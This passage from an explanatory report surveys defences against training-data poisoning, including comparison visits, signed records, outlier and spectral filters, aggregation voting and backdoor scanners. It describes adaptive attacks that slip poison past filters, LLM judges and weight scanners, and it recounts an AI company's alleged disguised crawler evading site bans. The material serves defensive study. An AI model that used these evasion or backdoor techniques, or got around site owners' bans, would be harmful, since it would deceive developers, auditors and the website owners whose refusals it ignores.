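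The collector doesn't need to fetch every page twice. If a site falsifies a share f of its pages, the chance that k randomly chosen comparisons include at least one false page is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

One comparison is enough to catch a site that falsifies every page. If a site falsifies 5% of its pages, 20 comparisons have a 64% chance of finding at least one false page, and 60 have a 95% chance. This assumes that a comparison always detects a false page and that the site doesn't spot the second visitor. No one has published figures on how well the method works against current tools.

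For web pages in general, Carlini and colleagues also suggest comparing sites, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. The Pravda network already has about 150, all publishing the same material, so a simple count of sites would make its stories look well supported. The rule would also discard true information that only one site has, such as a local newspaper's report of a council meeting.

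### Crawlers that hide their names

The second visit in this comparison works only if the site can't tell who is making it. A collector could hide its name on every visit. It would then see what people see, and cloaking would stop working. But site owners who had refused that collector in robots.txt, or blocked it by name, would no longer be able to keep it out that way.

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around websites' bans on crawling. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues) describes a test on newly bought domains that no search engine had listed. Cloudflare banned all crawlers from them in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed descriptions of their content.

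According to Corral and colleagues, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another crawler that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac took over. It used addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between networks. They counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, in addition to 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's name. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT read the ban and stopped crawling.

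iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* reports Perplexity's reply that an assistant is not crawling when it reads a page because a user has asked about it. Perplexity also accused Cloudflare of counting traffic from BrowserBase, an outside service that runs browsers for AI agents. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity* puts Perplexity's own use of that service at under 45,000 requests a day. If that is right, no more than 1.5% of the disputed traffic was Perplexity's.

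The BrowserBase explanation could account for the volume but not for the test, because Perplexity described the contents of domains that nobody else had a reason to visit. It is still disputed whether a ban on crawlers covers a page fetched for one user. Cloudflare has an interest in a strict answer because it sells tools for blocking bots, but its ChatGPT test shows that an assistant can obey the ban. The dispute was about live answers rather than training data, though a collector of training data could use the same disguise.

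A data collector that disguises its crawler might not gain much by doing so. Cloudflare's software identified all of the hidden traffic it observed as automated, and none of that traffic passed the tests that Cloudflare sets for suspicious visitors. Earlier, when Carlini and colleagues logged requests from the img2dataset program, it identified itself as a version of Firefox from February 2020. By then that version was so distinctive that the researchers could use it to recognise the program, and a hostile site owner could have done the same.

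Some AI companies are instead making their requests easier to identify. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, a program signs each request with a secret key, and the site verifies the signature with a public one. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests. Site owners would no longer mistake an impostor for a crawler they trust, but they could also target a specific crawler with false pages more accurately. Collectors who sign their requests will therefore need comparison visits more.

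A collector can meet both aims by making hidden visits only to pages that the owner lets its declared crawler copy. The owner has already agreed to the copying, and the hidden visit only checks that the copy is genuine. If the owner has refused, the collector has no copy to check and no reason to visit.

### Signed records of origin

Signatures can also show where data came from. A supplier calculates the hash of a file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this supplier signed this exact file. NSA and its partners recommend that anyone who later changes the data sign the new version too. They also recommend that collectors keep all versions in a ledger where people can add entries but can't change old ones without being detected. If the ledger fails its check before a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

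Carlini and colleagues propose something similar for lists of web addresses, modelled on the public logs that browsers use to check websites' security certificates. A maintainer who gave one developer a clean list and another a poisoned one would then risk discovery.

A valid signature doesn't make a statement true. The Pravda network could put a valid signature on every article it publishes. The agencies make this point about content credentials, signed labels that record who made a picture and how they edited it. Requiring signatures would also shut out honest people who publish anonymously, along with nearly everything already on the web.

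The records are most useful after a collector finds a poisoned file, because the collector can then look up everything else from the same supplier and retrain without it. A supplier who expects this has more to lose from being caught, so in the inspection game the collector can check less often.

### Reference data and fresh samples

Hashes and signatures can't reveal what an adversary has kept out of the data, so a collector also needs a second set of examples from a source that the adversary doesn't know about or can't influence. An antivirus company, for example, might train a malware detector on recordings from a sandbox and test it on recordings from customers' computers. The second set is useful only if the collector keeps it out of training and doesn't publicize its source.

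The NSA and its partners advise developers to keep their training and test sets from overlapping. This is necessary but not enough, because if developers split the same sandbox recordings into training and test sets without overlap, both sets will still lack any behaviour missing from the recordings.

Detecting rare behaviour also requires a large reference set. If one payment in a thousand uses a new kind of fraud, a bank needs about 3,000 correctly labelled payments to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. With 10,000 it can expect about ten, enough to notice if the detector misses them all. Checking that many payments by hand is expensive, so a bank may have to concentrate on the kinds of account where it is most worried about missing a new kind of fraud.

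The set goes out of date once the adversary changes its methods, and the timing of new samples matters as much as their number. Suppose the bank takes fresh samples on the first three days of every month. A fraudster who knows this can stop on those days and use his trick freely on the others. If the bank instead samples each day with a probability of 10%, it does about the same amount of work, but a fraudster who uses the trick every day for two weeks has only a 0.9¹⁴, or 23%, chance of avoiding every sampling day. (Even then, the sample has to include one of his payments.)

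The agencies suggest using the speed of a change in the data to tell drift from an attack, since drift is usually gradual and attacks are more often abrupt. This test works poorly against an informed opponent. An attacker who imitates corrupted sensors while an industrial plant retrains its detector can introduce the false readings as gradually as he likes. An abrupt change may also be real and worth learning from, as when an army switches its radars to wartime settings. Testing the retrained detector on an old reference set can help, because if it now misses attacks it used to catch, it has probably learned from bad data, however slowly the data changed.

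### Publishing sources and methods

European law requires summaries of training data, which limits how much a collector can keep secret. The summaries list the top domains, so authors can check for sites that carry their work. An adversary can use the same list to decide which lapsed domain to buy or where to post comments.

The summaries probably help adversaries only modestly. Site owners already need the crawlers' names to block them, and anyone could guess many of the largest domains. The summaries describe data that the company has already collected, so they help an attacker only if the next collection resembles the last. They also leave out the filtering details that an attacker would need to write pages that pass the filters.

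Openness also helps defenders. Researchers could count Poison Fountain's pages and the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl because the archive is public. Outsiders can't do the same with the data that commercial crawlers collect. A collector can publish its past sources and general rules while choosing future collection dates at random, much as the collector in the inspection game announces how often it checks but not which batches.

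### What governments recommend

The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners recommends that dataset publishers provide hashes, periodically download the data again to check for changes, and certify as best they can that the dataset was clean on release. Users should discard anything that fails the hash check. NIST's taxonomy also recommends this use of hashes as a basic precaution, and advises treating the finished model as an untrusted component to limit the harm from bad outputs.

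Some of this advice would be hard to follow. The agencies want publishers to verify every changed item, or remove or flag it, which for CC-3M would have meant 1.8 million pictures. They also advise organisations that can't examine web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. Taken literally, that would rule out most of the text behind today's language models for all but the richest developers. The agencies call filtering at that scale a best-effort task for which they can't yet prescribe precise methods.

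One of their suggestions, adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, conflicts with later evidence. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor even when the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold. Extra data may still help against general sabotage, where the proportion of poisoned data matters.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) updated its guidance on AI supply chains in March with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA. The new text, which New Zealand's agency publishes as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, is more explicit about the limits of hashes. A hash can confirm that a file matches what the source published, but can't reveal changes made before publication. The agencies therefore want organisations to keep outside data on isolated machines and test it before letting it into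 their own systems. They consider prevention often more effective than detection. Hershkovitz likewise urges governments to require records of origin when a dataset is first built, instead of waiting until a model goes into service.

The 2026 text also says that the 2025 guidance confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The 2025 guidance explains how such attacks work, but it names no incident, and Carlini and colleagues, whose research it cites, found no real case.

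## Filters and training methods when the adversary knows them

Even a careful collector who trains on outside data has to allow for some of it being poisoned. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defences by when the collector uses them: removing suspicious items before training, limiting their effect during training, or examining and repairing the finished model. The last option usually requires full access to the model and a small set of clean data.

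Several of these defences did well against attackers who ignored them and then failed against attackers who had planned around them.

### Removing outliers

To remove outliers, a collector turns each training item into a list of numbers, such as an email's word counts, and scores how unusual the item is. One filter scores a spam email by its distance from the average spam email, and another by its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour. The collector discards the items with the highest scores and trains on the rest. The collector reasons that poison has to look different from clean data, because an item that resembles all the others would hardly change the model.

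*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested outlier removal on linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as a simple spam filter does. The attacks were designed to do as much damage as possible, without taking filters into account. Their poisoned points lay far from the genuine ones, so removing outliers prevented much of the damage. A cruder attack, which only mislabels genuine items, was much harder to detect. It did less harm than the other attacks when there was no filter, but more when there was one.

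### Testing each item's effect

A collector can also test each item by retraining the model without it, comparing both versions on trusted examples, and discarding the item if the model does better without it. This method works only if the poison lowers accuracy on those examples and a single item has a measurable effect. Paudice and colleagues point out that the method requires training a new model for every item tested and can overfit when data are scarce.

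Influence functions estimate the same effect without retraining. In a set of n items, removing item z changes the test loss by about

(1/n) g · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, g is the gradient of the test loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A clearly negative value marks z as harmful.

Backdoors are a problem for both versions. The trusted examples don't contain the trigger, so the poison does no visible harm on them. And if an adversary plants 300 documents where 250 would have been enough, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures that addresses the second problem by considering the joint influence of a group of items. In tests with 19 attack setups, the filter suppressed a variety of attacks without being told how much poison there was. It is still limited by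 attackers who know the method and by false alarms on clean data.

A test that needs less computation uses only the model's loss on each item. In theory, a model learns ordinary data faster than poison, so the poison still has a high loss partway through training. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that this test missed poison that consisted of refusals to answer. The model had learned to refuse before the attack, so its loss on those examples was low.

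### Looking for a separate group inside the model

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses the poisoned model to find the poisoned training items. A neural network turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers that the last layers use to choose a label. Because a trigger alone is enough to determine the label, training tends to give it a strong signal in the representation. The poisoned items then form a separate group within their class.

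The method works on one class at a time:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and take the representation R(xᵢ) of every item in the class.
2. Subtract the class average R̄, and find the direction v in which the results vary most.
3. Give each item the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as the largest amount of poison expected.
5. Train a new model from scratch on what is left.

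The collector therefore needs an upper limit on the amount of poison, and the poison has to be clearly separate from the clean data. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the averages of the two groups are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ limits how widely either group spreads in any direction. That distance is about 11σ with 5% poison, 35σ with 0.5%, and 4,900σ with 250 poisoned documents among a billion. The proof is therefore of little use for web text, which also has no classes to search one by one. The method can still work at shorter distances, but without a guarantee.

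CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. With 250 poisoned pictures in the training data, a model gave the attacker's label to more than 90% of pictures containing the trigger. Filtering the data and retraining the model brought the error on those pictures to within 1% of a clean model's.

### Points placed to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, let the attacker plan for the filters. Their attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and may add 3% to the training set. The collector discards the most unusual 5% of each class. The researchers used five filters:

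| Filter | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Distance | Items far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Items far from that average along the line between the two classes |
| Loss | Items that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Items that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Items far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

They ran each filter separately and judged each attack by its effect under the filter that weakened it most, since a real attacker may not know which filter to expect.

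Some of the filters are easy to fool with near-copies. If an attacker adds six almost identical emails, each has five close neighbours, however strange all six are. The repetition also makes the model fit them more closely, which lowers their loss. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common two-class linear classifiers and a filter with fixed limits, copies of just two points, one in each class, can achieve anything that a scattered set can. The attacker can add a little random noise to the copies so that a search for exact duplicates misses them.

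Copies don't get past the two filters based on class averages, because 3% of the data barely moves an average. Since the averages are so stable, the attacker can also predict which points those filters will keep and search only among them.

In the best attacks, the adversary also started by choosing a bad model, one that made many mistakes on test data but still fitted the training data fairly well. The adversary then looked for points that would lead training towards that model. These points have a low loss under the model that the collector ends up with, so the loss filter keeps them.

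The attacker added about 124 emails to a set of 4,137 spam and ordinary emails from the company Enron, and the classifier's error rose from 3% to 24%. Adding 750 reviews to a set of 25,000 film reviews from the website IMDB, which the classifier had to sort into positive and negative, raised the error from 12% to 29%. None of the earlier attacks that the researchers tried got past the filters. Even with some of the new improvements, one of them raised the error on the emails to only 10% when it didn't aim to produce a particular bad model.

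The first of the new attacks did less damage on some other tasks, raising the error from 1% to 8% when the classifier had to tell dogs from fish, and hardly at all when it had to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7. A person could also have noticed some of the poisoned emails, because they were lists of word counts that might not form sentences.

The loss filter removed much of the damage when the collector used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, or trained for a shorter time. The attacks still worked against the other four filters. A collector therefore gains something from keeping its training procedure secret only if it uses a filter that depends on that procedure.

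### Hiding inside the representation

Filters that search a model's representations have a similar weakness. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019), a filter called activation clustering, which splits the examples in each class into two groups, cut the success of an ordinary backdoor to between 0% and 1.9%. When the attacker designed the backdoor to make the groups overlap, it still worked more than 75% of the time after filtering. But that attacker had control of the training, which someone who posts pictures on the web does not have.

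Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, achieved the same by adding data alone. They left the correct label on half or two thirds of the training pictures with the trigger and mislabelled the rest. The trigger then no longer determines the label, so the model has to use the rest of the picture too, and its representation of a poisoned picture stays closer to that of a clean one. They also used faint or partial triggers in the training pictures and used the full trigger only on the finished model, where it had to be strong enough to work.

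They put 150 mislabelled pictures into CIFAR-10 and compared two versions of their attack with six existing ones. The table shows what share of those pictures each filter removed.

| Filter | Six ordinary attacks | Adaptive attack, blended trigger | Adaptive attack, patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
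| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

After SPECTRE, the best of the four filters, screened the data, the ordinary backdoors worked at most 8% of the time, but the two adaptive ones worked 69% and 95% of the time.

Hiding the trigger makes it work less often. With no filter, the blended trigger worked 89% of the time in its ordinary form and 77% in its adaptive form. An attacker who plants more pictures to gain influence is also easier to catch. The adaptive attacks became much easier to find with 1,000 mislabelled pictures, because that many examples give the trigger a strong signal again.

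*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of a spectral filter on poisoned images that did not rely on visible triggers or false labels. The filter could pick 135 suspects from a class of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, while picking 135 at random would have found about 17.

The outlier filters and the representation filters both fail because they rely on poison being far from clean data, and an attacker can place the poison closer (*Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, 2022).

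### Guarantees from separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a training method that makes no assumption about what poison looks like. The collector divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. A hash of each item determines its part, so adding one item can't move any of the others.

Suppose that 51 models vote 38 to 13 for label A over label B. One added item reaches only one model, so it can change only one vote. Each changed vote takes one from A and gives one to B, which cuts the lead by two. After 12 added items, the vote is at worst 26 to 25, and A still wins. A 13th could turn the result around. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, no r added or removed items can change the result as long as

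r ≤ (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing item counts as removing one and adding another, so these 51 models can withstand only six alterations.

An adversary gains nothing by knowing how this works, because the guarantee already assumes the worst case, in which every added picture reaches a different model and changes its vote. It therefore holds even though Levine and Feizi's hash for a picture is just the sum of its pixel values, which would let an attacker easily choose which model each picture reaches. The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided that the trigger wouldn't fool the models without poisoned training data.

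The guarantee is only that the poison can't change the answer, which may be wrong even without it. With more models, each learns from less data and makes more mistakes. The last column shows how many pictures an adversary can add or remove with at least half of the test pictures still certain to get the correct label.

| Task | Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
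| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Recognizing digits is easy enough that a model can learn something from 20 examples. On harder tasks, adding models lowers accuracy so much that the protection gets weaker.

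To resist 250 added items however ties are broken, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires more than 500 models even if they all agree. If 60% of the models chose one answer and 20% another, it would take more than 1,250. Dividing the 5.9 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 among 501 models would give each about 12 billion. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, the collector would have 501 models of roughly 600 million parameters each instead of one large model. A chatbot also writes one token at a time rather than choosing among a few labels, so the winning token would need a big enough lead every time.

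Protecting against false labels alone is much easier. If the collector trusts its pictures but not the annotators, every model can learn from all the pictures, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. Using 1,000 models this way, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and half of the test pictures were safe against 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later version of the voting scheme that uses each item in several models and gives somewhat stronger guarantees. There may not be much more to gain, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting schemes like these are within a constant factor of the best possible defence. This holds only if the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible.

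### Filtering text for language models

Public quality filters don't check for poison, and ready-made security scanners don't reliably detect it. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several scanners on prompts containing triggers. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of the prompts in which look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters. When the trigger was an inserted word, all the scanners missed nearly all the prompts.

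A stronger filter uses a language model to read every example. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built poisoned data to get past this kind of filter. They prompted a model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that matched a list of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament", or in which GPT-5.1-mini detected any trace of affection for the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers, with examples such as an explanation that an API is "a software intermediary".

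Models trained on these answers nevertheless picked up the preference, even when they came from a different company than the model that wrote the answers. The researchers then told a GPT-5.1-mini judge exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, information a real collector would not have, and it still flagged no more than 6% of the examples. GPT-4.1 trained on the data named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers after a random tenth of the examples was removed, in 64% after the informed judge filtered them, and in 60% after another model reworded every one.

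The judge flagged every example in several older attacks, but it did badly here, partly because the attackers had already run almost the same judge themselves and removed whatever it flagged. That makes this a good test of an informed adversary who can buy access to the collector's filter. Rewording was a more independent check because the attackers hadn't prepared for it. In most cases it weakened the attack more than the judge did, without stopping it.

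A supplier of a whole fine-tuning dataset could use the attack, but someone who posts a few hundred comments on the web couldn't. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poison's share of the data, unlike in the 250-document experiment.

Filtering is more reliable when the collector knows which subject it wants to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering text related to biological threats out of pretraining data. The resulting models resisted deliberate attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. These attempts tested the models against an opponent, but one who acted only after training and had no chance to disguise text from the filter.

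### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Some scanners search the trained model instead of the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, which doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It has the model write text without a prompt, in the hope that the model repeats some of the poison it memorised. Among models with up to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 whose backdoor always gave the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. (Thirteen is few. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass this test about 5% of the time.)

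*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The backdoor wasn't designed to defeat the scanner, but an adversary who knew about the scanner could choose a similar trigger.

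Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested a scanner against an attacker who knew about it. The scanner calculates a statistic from the model's weights, without running the model, and identifies the token most likely to belong to the trigger. In two small models, it identified a correct token for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of the weights that the scanner reads, it identified a correct token for 0 of 16. In eight of those 16 models, the attacker also filled those untouched weights with random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. The attacker has to control the training, so the result applies to someone who uploads a finished model, not to someone who plants web pages.

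Other tools monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. These simple classifiers use the model's internal activity as input, and they ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time, even when their training examples didn't contain the trigger. Researchers had built the backdoored models for study and hadn't tried to make them fool a probe.

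Auditors can also question the model directly. Draganov and colleagues asked their models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had another model judge the answers. The judge flagged every test of the models with a constant preference, but also 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning worked much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Further clean training

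A collector can train the model further on trusted data instead of searching for the poison. This slowly weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. It is less dependable against an adversary who expects it, since Hu and colleagues showed that such an adversary can make poison that survives fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence on whether poisoning survives further training inconclusive.

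*Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites a more active method, targeted latent adversarial training. It disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway, so the collector doesn't have to know the trigger. It made backdoors easier to remove in the models tested, but isn't guaranteed to do so in other models.

### Running a fair adaptive test

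Koh and colleagues argue that a defence tested only against basic attacks can give a false sense of security. The studies in this section suggest how to run a better test:

1. *Fix the defence first.* Khilar wrote down the scanner's rule before creating the test triggers. Without that step, a researcher can adjust a threshold until it happens to suit the attacks at hand.
2. *State what the attacker knows and controls.* An attacker who can only add data is much weaker than one who trains the model. The main test should give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, and a second can show what happens when the attacker guesses some of it wrong.
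3. *Attack the defence directly.* The attacker should be free to try many variations, and the result that counts is the best of them, not the average. Each attack must also work when there is no defence, or a failure means nothing.
4. *Retrain and measure again.* Qi and colleagues report the share of poison removed, the share of clean data lost, the backdoor's success after retraining, and the new model's accuracy on clean inputs. The first figure can mislead on its own. Spectral signatures removed 54% of the poison in one ordinary attack, but the backdoor still worked 59% of the time.
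5. *Include controls.* Draganov and colleagues removed 10% of the data at random, to show how much an attack weakens simply because there is less data. Running the filter on a clean dataset shows how much it discards when there is nothing to find.

Such a test is deliberately harsh because it lets the attacker move last. In practice, as Souly and colleagues point out, an attacker has to choose the poison first, and the collector can inspect the data and the model afterwards. A page planted this year has to survive filters that researchers invent next year, so a collector should keep its training data and scan it again as methods improve. Khilar's results suggest one possible improvement. In eight of the 16 models that escaped the scanner, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places the scanner checks, and was missed only because of a higher score elsewhere. A scanner that examined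 each place separately might find those triggers, but it would need to be tested against an attacker who knew about the change.
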